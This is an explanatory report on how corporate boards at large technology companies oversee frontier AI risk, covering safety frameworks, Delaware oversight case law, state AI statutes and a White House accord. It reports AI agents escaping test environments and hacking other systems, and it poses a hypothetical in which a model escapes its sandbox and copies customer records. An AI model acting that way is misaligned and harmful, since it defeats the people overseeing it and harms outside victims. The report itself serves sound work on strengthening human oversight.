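# How corporate boards at large technology companies learn about and oversee advanced AI risk

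## What a board of directors does and what it must decide about advanced AI

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee the company on their behalf. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive, approves the company's largest commitments and is formally responsible for how the company handles serious risks. At Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, those risks now include advanced artificial intelligence. Developers of the most capable models test whether they can help someone build a biological weapon or evade human supervision. Most directors of these companies are not AI specialists, and they rely on the executives they are supposed to oversee for much of what they know.

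### How a board works

The average board in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, had 10.7 directors in 2025, according to the executive search firm Spencer Stuart (2025). Directors serve one-year terms at 89% of these companies, and at 88% a director who fails to win a majority of the votes must offer to resign, although the board can generally decline the offer. Elections are a weaker check on directors at Alphabet and Meta, where founders hold shares with extra votes.

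Management, meaning the chief executive and the other officers, runs the company and reports to the board. An independent director is a board member who is not an executive and has no material tie to the company. Under stock exchange rules, 86% of S&P 500 directors count as independent, and on 65% of boards the chief executive is the only director who is not independent. The chief executive can still have strong influence over the board, and at 39% of the companies, including Meta, also chairs it.

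Full boards meet infrequently. S&P 500 boards averaged 7.1 meetings a year, while Alphabet's board met six times and Meta's met twelve. Committees do much of the detailed work. Each is a small group of directors with a task that the board defines in a written charter. The New York Stock Exchange requires three committees, for audit, executive pay and nominating directors, and the average board has 4.1. Spencer Stuart found that 18% of boards had a standalone science and technology committee, but none did in communication services, where it places Alphabet and Meta.

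Lawyers sum up the division of labour between directors and managers as "noses in, fingers out". Giunta and Suvanto explain in *Board Oversight of AI* that directors ask searching questions about the main risks, while managers run the company's operations. Delaware law, which governs many large US companies, also requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system and respond to its warnings. Giunta and Suvanto think AI makes the division of labour harder to maintain, because directors who know little about the technology may engage too weakly to be useful or may start doing management's job.

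Each board must decide who at its company approves the release of a powerful AI model. Management ordinarily decides whether to launch a product, but a launch that could contribute to mass casualties seems closer to the commitments that boards keep for themselves. A board can require its own approval for certain releases, leave them to management on stated conditions, or ask only to be notified. It must also decide how much money to commit to building such models, how much risk to accept, and what it wants the people testing them to report.

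### Five terms from AI safety

A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest general capability that exists at the time. Companies sometimes draw the line differently for their own purposes. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) the yardstick is other Google models, so a model can count as "frontier" inside Google whatever its rank in the industry. (Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory.)

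*Misalignment* is a model's pursuit of aims, or use of means, that its developers and users did not intend. Google DeepMind has set a warning level for the abilities that would make misalignment dangerous. A model reaches that level when it can work out its own situation and evade basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Directors should distinguish this ability from the model's inclination to use it, which the company assesses separately.

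A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. Google DeepMind calls its own tests of this kind "early warning evaluations". Dangerous-capability evaluations are one of several sources of evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists outside research, consultation with experts, monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents.

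A *safety framework* is a company's published policy stating which AI capabilities call for which safeguards, and who decides. Companies include different capabilities. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and advanced autonomy, which includes the ability to do AI research. Google DeepMind's framework also covers weapons, cyber attacks and AI research, and adds large-scale manipulation of people. A director who reads only their own company's framework may not realize that the company chose which capabilities to include.

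A *system card* is a document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Google's equivalent is the model card, and for Gemini 3 it also published a report assessing the model against the framework's thresholds. Because these documents come out with the model, a director who first learns of a risk from one learns too late to affect the release.

### From the test team to the board

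Google has published enough about its process to let an outsider follow a model most of the way from the laboratory to the public.

Staff at Google DeepMind check a model after each round of post-training, the late stage of training that shapes its behaviour, to see whether it is materially more capable than the last version they assessed in full. A new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first external release, with a possible exception for small, low-risk releases to trusted testers. A later version gets one only if staff judge that its new capabilities could undermine the earlier case for calling the risk acceptable, so if they judge otherwise, people higher up have no new full assessment to read.

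Information can also be lost when a company does run a test. An evaluation measures what the testers managed to get the model to do, and outsiders may try harder. Google DeepMind acknowledges this and concludes that its evaluations need to be conservative. But someone who shortens a forty-page report to one slide may keep the finding that the model did not reach the threshold and leave out how hard the testers tried.

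Next, safety staff interpret the results. The framework has "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and "alert thresholds" set slightly below them. When a model crosses an alert threshold, staff work out how close it is to the critical level and write a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards, but it may include changing the alert threshold if staff judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Changing the threshold can be reasonable, since early thresholds are partly guesses. But a director would want to know whether staff added safeguards or changed the threshold, because "response plan completed" could describe either.

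When a model reaches a critical level, staff apply safeguards, assess the remaining risk and write a *safety case*, a structured argument that this risk is acceptable. For misuse risks, Google DeepMind considers both how well its safeguards work and what other publicly available models can do. If a competitor's model is similarly capable and has few safeguards, Google's release adds little extra danger. Google could therefore judge the risk acceptable because its safeguards work well or because a competitor has already released a similarly dangerous model, and a board should ask different questions in each case. The company also concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

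The decision then goes to executives. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the company's Launch Review forum approves model releases. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page lists other internal groups that advise, including a Responsibility and Safety Council, which the laboratory's chief operating officer co-chairs, and an AGI Safety Council led by its co-founder Shane Legg. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Executives weigh the technical findings against the launch date, and they can feel strong pressure not to delay. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that holding a release back "even by a month" could lose the United States its lead. A warning can soften at this stage without anyone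 lying, because an executive who has already decided that a risk is tolerable will naturally describe it that way to the board, and the tester who disagreed is probably not present.

Google has an AGI Futures Council on which senior managers sit with Alphabet directors. It offers "perspectives and recommendations" on long-term opportunities and risks but does not approve releases. The governance section of Google DeepMind's safety framework is a single paragraph that mentions escalation procedures without stating who receives the escalated matter. frontierrisk (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, called the section thin and criticised the reliance on internal judgment. Alphabet's directors may well hear about important releases in advance, but in these accounts of its governance, Google describes no point at which they must.

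Microsoft's process has a different weakness, which is that a model's risk rating affects how much review it gets. According to its entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, where companies describe their safety practices, Microsoft may deploy a model rated low or medium with appropriate safeguards, but a model rated high or critical needs further review and safeguards first. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* adds that a central process checks before release whether teams have dealt with the risks. In any process like this, whoever chooses between "medium" and "high" also influences how many other people will look at the model. A board that sees only the high ratings relies on that person's judgment but doesn't see which models were rated medium.

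In September 2024, OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into a committee of board members that can, together with the full board, delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns. HTML.it's *OpenAI lancerà nuovo comitato di sicurezza "indipendente"* noted that the committee's members also sit on the main board, which left its independence unclear. The committee also learns about safety evaluations from company management, so its ability to judge whether to delay a release depends on the quality of management's briefings.

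### What different boards can decide

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon build frontier models inside much larger businesses. On paper, their boards have the widest range of options. They can approve or refuse the spending, make a safety framework binding on management, reserve the decision on some releases for themselves, and replace a chief executive who ignores them. In practice, they must divide their time between AI safety and advertising, cloud computing, retail, antitrust cases and other company business, and a model may reach them as one component of a product plan.

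Nvidia mainly supplies the chips that developers use to train and run their models. Its board can decide which customers to supply, on what terms, and which AI companies to invest in. It cannot decide whether a customer releases a model, and selling chips gives Nvidia no automatic right to see the model's test results. Nvidia has nevertheless joined five developers in signing the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, whose signatories aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

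Microsoft, Amazon and Google build AI themselves, but Microsoft also invests in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic. On these investments, their boards are in a position closer to Nvidia's. They can set the size and terms of an investment, and they can negotiate for information or a right of review. Microsoft and OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was a panel that reviewed frontier models before release rather than a corporate board elected by shareholders. AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, mentions this panel. An investor that negotiates no such right may learn of a dangerous model only when the public does.

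OpenAI and Anthropic are primarily AI developers, with no older business. Both are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of those the company affects. This gives their directors a stronger basis for delaying a profitable release on safety grounds. OpenAI's committee has express power to do so, and an outside trust helps elect Anthropic's directors. Their boards are useful comparisons, but an Alphabet or Amazon director cannot simply copy them, because those companies have a different legal purpose and different people choose their directors.

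### The information gap

Most members of these boards are part-time. US public-company directors told Spencer Stuart (2024) that they spend an average of 242 hours a year on a board, including preparation and travel. Another Spencer Stuart survey, which is undated, put the average at 321 hours, based on a follow-up that only 95 directors answered. Even 321 hours is only about eight working weeks, and it has to cover accounts, pay, strategy, succession and acquisitions. A director who spent a tenth of the 242 hours on AI safety would give it about 24 hours a year. The average independent director of an S&P 500 company serves on 2.1 public boards in total.

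Few directors start with the relevant background. In Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot*, 37% of new directors had been chief executives and 27% came from finance. They learn about AI mostly from the company itself. In Deloitte's *Board use of AI*, a small survey with 69 responses on this question, 77% said their boards had used management briefings or education sessions to improve their grasp of AI over the previous six months, compared with 39% for courses outside board meetings and 26% for presentations by external experts. Law firms also tend to direct boards to management. In *AI Safety*, Kumayama, Levi and colleagues sensibly suggest that directors ask executives whether anyone checked that an AI tool was safe, accurate and fair before the company started using it, but this still leaves boards relying on management for the answer.

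In Spencer Stuart's 2024 survey, 74% of directors said their meetings were long enough to cover the relevant topics, although 41% wanted more discussion of AI and several complained that management presentations took up too much of the agenda. Meeting length may not be the main problem, because another hour of briefing from the same executives gives directors more detail but no independent way to check it.

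Few outsiders could check either a company's accounts or its claims about AI risk unaided. For accounts, boards have an outside auditor who tests management's figures against settled accounting standards, and an audit committee that meets 8.1 times a year on average. Companies identify 29% of all S&P 500 directors as financial experts for audit purposes. Frontier AI has no equally settled standard for outsiders to test management's claims against. Google DeepMind describes the science of AI risk assessment as still developing, so a director who asks for a second opinion on a safety case may find that the second expert has to use judgment on the same points as the first.

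## Know what courts require directors to oversee

Courts require directors to make an honest effort at oversight, but do not expect them to evaluate a safety case as an expert would. Most of the case law on this duty comes from Delaware, where Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia have long been incorporated. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, but courts outside Delaware often look to Delaware's decisions.

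### Care, loyalty and business judgment

Directors owe their company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit rather than their own or a friend's. When shareholders challenge a decision, judges start from the business judgment rule, a presumption that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless the shareholders overcome that presumption, judges will not consider whether the decision was wise. A board can therefore approve a $50 billion data centre without breaching either duty, even if the data centre turns out to be useless.

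Directors can also do harm by never looking at a problem. The oversight duty, which lawyers often call the Caremark duty after a 1996 Delaware decision, covers this. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's main risks to them, or if they have such a system and consciously disregard its warnings. A system that works badly is not in itself a breach. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Chief Justice Strine wrote for the Delaware Supreme Court that boards have great discretion to design a system that suits their business, but they do have to try.

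### Why directors seldom pay

Either kind of breach requires bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. Vice Chancellor Glasscock explained the reason for this requirement in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), a suit over a cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds. Delaware lets companies include a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, even grossly negligent ones, and such clauses are very common. A charter can't excuse bad faith, so shareholders who want damages must show that the directors knew they were failing to do their job.

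Delaware courts recognise three forms of bad faith: intentionally acting for a purpose other than the company's interests, intending to break the law, and intentionally failing to act despite a known duty. A director who forgot to ask about AI safety, or who asked and misunderstood the answer, has done none of these.

Shareholders also face a procedural obstacle. When poor oversight costs a company money, the company is the injured party, and its board decides whether to sue. A shareholder can sue on the company's behalf (a derivative suit) without first asking the board only if at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially, for example because they would probably be liable themselves. The shareholder has to show this with specific facts before gaining the power to question directors under oath. Glasscock wrote that oversight claims had multiplied but remained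 among the hardest to get past a motion to dismiss.

### What Blue Bell's directors did not hear

*Marchand* is the best-known oversight claim to survive a motion to dismiss. Blue Bell, a large American ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, a dangerous bacterium, and three people died in 2015. The company recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workforce. It then ran short of cash and accepted an investment that diluted its existing shareholders. A shareholder sued the directors and two executives. The court was deciding only whether the suit could go ahead, so it took the shareholder's account of the facts as true.

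According to that account, management had years of warnings. Between 2009 and 2013, federal and state inspectors repeatedly found problems in the plants, including condensation dripping into cartons. Five tests for listeria came back positive in 2013 and ten in 2014. The minutes of the board's 2014 meetings recorded no discussion of listeria, although in September an executive told the directors that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. On 13 February 2015 the company learned that Texas health officials had found listeria in its products. The board met six days later and did not discuss it. Directors first heard about the problem the following week, after a limited recall had begun, and they left the response to management. In late March, after a second recall, they passed a resolution expressing support for the chief executive.

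Strine noted that Blue Bell's board had no committee responsible for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring management to pass on safety reports. The directors argued that the company had safety manuals, commissioned audits and underwent government inspections, and that management regularly briefed them on "operational issues". Strine rejected both arguments. He reasoned that the manuals and inspections showed what management did, not how the board oversaw safety, and that managers at any company discuss operations at board meetings, so no board could fail the test if such briefings were enough.

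He called food safety "mission critical" because Blue Bell made essentially one product, which customers would buy only if they trusted it, and because food safety was the company's central legal obligation. Courts expect the board itself to monitor such a risk. The lower court had dismissed the suit as a complaint about how well Blue Bell's controls worked. The Supreme Court reversed because it could infer that no board-level controls existed.

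A company can therefore have skilled testers, a detailed safety framework and an executive launch review, yet its directors can still be exposed to liability if none of the findings regularly reach them. Blue Bell's board lacked a committee whose charter named the risk, meeting dates for discussing it, and a written rule on what management must report, all of which are easy to provide.

*Marchand* is also relevant to boards with close ties to a founder, because it shows that personal ties can count against a director's impartiality. The shareholder's separate claim against the two executives had failed in the lower court because he was one vote short of showing that the board could not be impartial. The Supreme Court counted W.J. Rankin, a retired finance chief, as the missing vote because he owed his career to the family that ran Blue Bell, and the family had led a fundraising campaign that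 put his name on a college building. Rankin had once voted against the chief executive on a governance question, but Strine thought that suing someone was a much bigger step than voting against him.

### Why the SolarWinds claim failed

In the SolarWinds attack, Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates to the company's main product. The attack affected up to 18,000 customers, and the share price fell by almost 40%. Two board committees were responsible for cybersecurity. One heard a briefing in February 2019, but a follow-up tentatively scheduled for January 2020 never took place. Shareholders alleged that the full board never discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's stock market listing and the attack. The company used the password "solarwinds123" until at least November 2019.

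Glasscock agreed that cybersecurity was mission-critical for companies that provide online services, but he dismissed the suit. He found that the committees were real and that the briefing was an act of oversight. An outsider had told the IT team about the password, but nobody alleged that the directors knew about it, so he had no basis to infer that they had knowingly ignored it. "Carelessness absent scienter is not bad faith", he wrote. Scienter means knowledge that one's conduct is improper. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2023.

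In board reporting, SolarWinds differed from Blue Bell only in having two committees with the risk in their charters and one recorded briefing. Glasscock thought the committees' conduct looked "far from ideal" in hindsight. His decision shows how little a board can do and still avoid liability, and it is a poor guide to how much a board should do. More thorough reporting protects directors further. In August 2026 the court dismissed a suit over an aircraft accident at Boeing because the board had robust reporting and had used its judgment in responding, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*.

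### Breaking the law and taking a business risk

SolarWinds also differed from Blue Bell because it was the victim of a crime, and the shareholders identified no law that the company had broken. Directors may not let the company break the law, but they may decide how much to spend on preventing attacks. A judge who second-guessed that decision after an attack would be replacing their business judgment with hindsight. Glasscock noted that no Delaware court had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor a business risk, although he could imagine an extreme case in which one might.

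The shareholders tried to establish a legal duty by citing guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of public companies, and a cybersecurity guide from the New York Stock Exchange. Neither was enough, because the SEC guidance concerned what companies disclose and did not set rules for managing cybersecurity, and the exchange's guide was not binding.

Many AI safety commitments are voluntary, like the White House Accord, or are safety frameworks that the company wrote itself and can usually amend. If management breaks one of these commitments, a shareholder can argue that the directors ignored a duty they knew they had, but would find it much harder to argue that the directors let the company break the law.

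### Executives, and the Meta settlement

The Court of Chancery held in January 2023 that executives owe the oversight duty too. McDonald's shareholders had sued the company's former head of human resources, accusing him of ignoring signs of sexual harassment. An executive's duty normally covers only their own part of the business, but it includes passing serious warnings upward. The head of an AI laboratory who withheld a tester's warning from the board could therefore face a claim even if the directors, who never heard it, could not. Shareholders would still have to prove bad faith. A few weeks later, the court dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had responded to the warnings they received.

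Meta's directors were the defendants in the first oversight case to reach trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). In 2012 the company, then called Facebook, agreed with regulators to get users' permission before sharing their data. The Federal Trade Commission later found that Facebook had violated the agreement and fined it $5 billion in 2019, as Claims Journal (2025) recounts. Shareholders accused the board of repeatedly failing to stop privacy violations and of agreeing to the fine to shield Mark Zuckerberg from personal liability. Unlike the SolarWinds shareholders, they could point to a binding obligation and a regulator's finding that the company had broken it.

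The trial began on 16 July 2025, and the two sides settled after one day of testimony. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports that the shareholders had originally sought at least $7 billion. The settlement is less than 3% of that, and insurers will pay it to Meta itself. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Meta also agreed to tighten its privacy monitoring, make it harder to retaliate against employees who report privacy problems, and adopt a code of conduct for directors. The court had approved the deal by April 2026. No judge decided whether the directors had breached their duty, so other boards have no ruling to learn from. AI companies would do best to copy the term on retaliation, because an employee who feels safe raising a problem may be the board's only way to learn about something management has left out.

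### Company records, and leaving Delaware

Because shareholders need specific facts so early, the survival of an oversight suit often depends on their right to inspect company records. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute gives them this right if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. The Blue Bell shareholder based his case on omissions from the board's minutes, while in the SolarWinds case the minutes of one committee briefing helped the directors.

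Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. They can now mostly obtain formal documents, such as minutes and the materials given to the board or its committees. To get emails, they must usually show a compelling need. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. The change makes a board's formal records more important. Minutes that record the warning, the directors' questions and their decision can be used to defend directors who did their job, or as evidence against those who did not. An entry that reads only "management gave an update on AI" is of little use for either purpose.

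Some companies have left Delaware. Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, and Dropbox moved to Nevada in 2025. Texas now allows public companies to block derivative suits by shareholders who own less than a set percentage of the stock, which the company can set as high as 3%. At a company worth $3 trillion, a shareholder could need $90 billion of stock to bring such a suit. In Nevada, directors are personally liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. A company's state of incorporation normally determines its directors' duties wherever shareholders sue, so anyone assessing a board should first check where the company is incorporated.

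### The AI lawsuits so far

Attorneys at the law firm Akerman wrote in Law360's *Operational AI Washing* that no final Delaware decision had yet applied the oversight duty to a failure of AI governance. Recent shareholder suits could produce one, or at least a ruling elsewhere. In November 2026, a shareholder sued Alphabet's leaders in a California federal court. The shareholder alleges that the board ignored signs that the company was unlawfully training AI on creative works, images and voiceprints, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*, reports that the defendants are chief executive Sundar Pichai and 12 others, and that the shareholder links $169.6 billion of share buybacks to risks that he or she says investors never saw.

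Apple's directors face a similar suit over copyright (Konnath, 2026, *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*). A shareholder of Super Micro Computer accuses its leaders of enabling a scheme to send AI technology to China in violation of export controls (Lotshaw, 2026, *Super Micro Board Sued Over Alleged China Diversions*). Another suit, over child safety at Meta, followed a $17 billion settlement with state enforcers (Berg, 2026, *Meta Brass Put Pay Over Kids, Investor Says, Citing $17B Deal*). The three AI suits all allege that the company broke an existing law, which the SolarWinds shareholders could not show.

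The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 have led outsiders to sue OpenAI, but neither of the two suits asks directors to repay the company. LASST, a public interest law group, sued in September over the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*), and California's attorney general sued in November. The derivative suits reported so far do not concern the break-ins.

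### A hypothetical suit over a break-in

Suppose a Delaware company runs a large social network and trains frontier models. The company's staff switch off a new model's safeguards to measure how well it can hack. The model escapes the test environment, breaks into three other companies and copies their customer records. The company pays the victims $400 million, and a shareholder sues the directors to recover that money for the company.

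The shareholder would first try to show that AI safety is mission-critical. The directors would answer that the company depends on advertising revenue, whereas Blue Bell sold only ice cream. The shareholder could point to the company's spending on AI and to what it tells investors about its future. A judge might well accept this argument, given how readily Glasscock accepted the importance of cybersecurity, but it is untested.

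The outcome would then depend largely on the board's records. If no committee had responsibility for AI safety and the minutes mentioned AI only in connection with new products, the shareholder could argue, as in *Marchand*, that there was no reporting system. If a committee met every quarter and heard only that testing was going well, the directors would probably win, even if engineers had twice seen the model probe the limits of its test environment. The committee would count as a system, and directors cannot consciously ignore a warning they never received. This gives directors little legal reason to look for bad news. An executive who kept the engineers' reports from the committee might be easier to sue than the directors.

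The shareholder would have the best case if the committee had received the bad news. Its papers might have described both earlier incidents and included the safety team's request to stop testing until engineers had fixed the isolation, while the minutes recorded no response. The directors would say that they had weighed the risk against the cost of delay, but that defense would be much stronger if the minutes showed them doing so.

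Another question is whether the company broke the law. SolarWinds was the victim of a hack, but here the company's own model did the hacking. The directors would argue that anti-hacking laws generally punish intentional acts, and that nobody at the company intended a break-in. The suits against OpenAI may help settle this. LASST alleges a breach of California's anti-hacking law, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. The state relies on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a claim about harm to the community, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified, Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026)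 reports. That response might hurt a director more than it helps, because if the whole industry knows that models escape from tests, a director can less easily claim to have been unaware of the danger. However, Glasscock held that general industry warnings are not enough to prove bad faith.

The case would change if a statute required developers to follow their published safety frameworks and report serious incidents to a regulator within 15 days. If the framework promised isolated testing and the directors knew that the isolation had failed, they could no longer defend carrying on as a business risk, because they would have been allowing the company to break the law. A decision to keep the incident from the regulator would be just as hard to defend. The shareholder would still have to prove what the directors knew. The directors could not rely on management's compliance alone, since Blue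 Bell's compliance with some food safety rules did not show that its board was monitoring food safety.

The statute's wording would matter a great deal. If it required the company to publish a framework but not to follow it, a judge could treat the statute like the disclosure guidance in SolarWinds and find that it set no rules for how the company tests its models.

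## Know which AI rules and pledges involve the board

California already has the stricter kind of statute. SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so directors who know their company is ignoring its framework can't defend this as a business risk. SB 53 also mentions directors, which is unusual. Most AI rules place duties on the company and leave the board's duties to the general law of oversight. The commitment that gives directors the most to do, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary.

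### State laws

SB 53 applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue. These developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That amount is negligible for a company of Alphabet's size, and its directors have more reason to fear a lawsuit alleging that the violation resulted from their failure of oversight.

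The provision on directors concerns warnings from staff. A company must give employees who work on these risks an anonymous internal channel for reporting that its activities pose a catastrophic danger or that it has broken the statute. At least once a quarter, it must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors. It need not share a report with a director or officer whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing.

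Employee reports give directors information that doesn't depend on what executives think is worth mentioning, but they cover only what employees choose to report. A quarter without reports could mean that testing went well or that staff don't trust the reporting channel. SB 53 does not require management to send directors the results of dangerous-capability evaluations.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced it in December 2025, she said that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Her announcement mentioned no duty for directors, but if management waits for a quarterly committee meeting to report incidents, the state could learn of one almost three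 months before the committee does.

Illinois's SB 315 adds audits starting in 2028. Directors should ask to see the results even if management doesn't have to send them, because an auditor's finding that a safeguard has failed is harder to dismiss than an engineer's worry.

A board should assume that state AI laws apply until a court or Congress decides otherwise, because an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Directors may hear that they can ignore these laws because the federal government is trying to override them. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) describes the attempts. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI regulation. President Trump then issued an executive order that provided for a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. He also told the Federal Trade Commission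 (FTC) to explain when federal law overrides state laws that alter a model's truthful outputs. That theory hardly fits a law about safety frameworks and incident reports, and Moriarty finds no meaningful argument in the FTC's proposed statement for freeing companies from state AI laws.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning harms on a very large scale, but lets them decide who inside the company is responsible. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) adds some of the detail. The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, and only a limited number of providers need its safety chapter.

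A company that follows the safety chapter assigns responsibility for systemic risk at five levels. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the first is "the management body in its supervisory function or another independent body". The phrase reflects how many European companies have one board to run the company and another to supervise it. An American company has a single board, which supervises. The second level is the management body in its executive function, which in an American company means management. The third is operational teams, and the fourth and fifth are internal and external auditors, if the company has them.

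A company can meet the Code's expectations for the first level by assigning oversight to a board committee, such as the audit or risk committee. It should also have a senior executive who monitors systemic risk without running research or product development, and someone who gives the supervising body assurance that the whole process works. However, the company may choose "another independent body" instead of a board committee. An outside council could then supervise while the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, know little about it.

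Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Providers that have not signed must show in another way that they comply with the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $200 billion in revenue could owe $6 billion. The fines are for breaking the Act, and departing from the Code does not necessarily break it.

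### The Accord's four layers

The White House Accord gives directors a larger role than any of these rules. It fits on one page, much of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities of its models and their alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways.
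2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the people in the first three layers, receives their reports and ensures that problems get fixed.

Infosecurity Magazine links the promise about hacking to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, in which models reached systems outside their test environments.

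Suppose a company has software that should stop a model from reaching the internet during a test. The engineers who run the software are the first layer. The internal team finds an unguarded route around it, which the engineers say they have closed. The external evaluator then tries the same route and gets through on one attempt in five. A committee that receives all three reports can see that the engineers consider the problem solved and the evaluator does not. If it received only a summary from management, it might read that the company had found and fixed a weakness.

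The signatories promised that the committee would "ensure any issues identified are remediated". This is more demanding than Delaware's oversight duty, which requires only a good-faith effort, and it is a lot to ask of part-time directors. The internal team has much the same task, so the committee's charter should state which problems the team can close alone and which need the committee's agreement.

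### Signatories and dates

Sundar Pichai signed Trump's "super intelligence" accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the same White House meeting but did not sign. Apple did not attend, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*.

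Microsoft and Amazon have therefore accepted the European code but not the Accord, while Meta has done the opposite. Zuckerberg was the Accord's main author. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) recounts reports by Semafor and Politico that the idea came from Zuckerberg's conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House lunch, and Huang helped to gather support. Meta's directors will be checking the company's compliance with a pledge that their chairman drafted.

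Executives signed the Accord, but only a board can create a board committee, so a company cannot keep its fourth promise until its directors act. For Google, those directors are Alphabet's, and for xAI they are presumably those of SpaceX, which now owns it.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for implementing the internal controls. They also committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They promised only that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by that date, according to CNA's account of a White House statement.

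In this order, an auditor could start work a month before the company has minimum standards to test against. A committee that meets in late January may have no audit results to read. The meeting's stated purpose, to review the company's compliance with the Accord, is also narrow. Directors could confirm that the company has an internal team and has hired an auditor without hearing anything about the models. They would do better to ask for the internal team's first findings and the date the auditor's findings are due.

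The federal government may soon say more about what it expects. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to do its work. It has also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, and one of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

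### Arguments over the Accord

Supporters can point out that the Accord applies a well-tried method. According to an article in the National Law Review, banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies already combine management's controls with internal testing, independent testing and board oversight, because management should not be the only judge of whether its own controls work. The article adds that a requirement for effective, independently tested controls may stay useful longer than detailed rules on how to build a model, because the technology changes so quickly. It also says that taking safety problems to directors is valuable when a company has strong financial reasons to release a model before resolving them.

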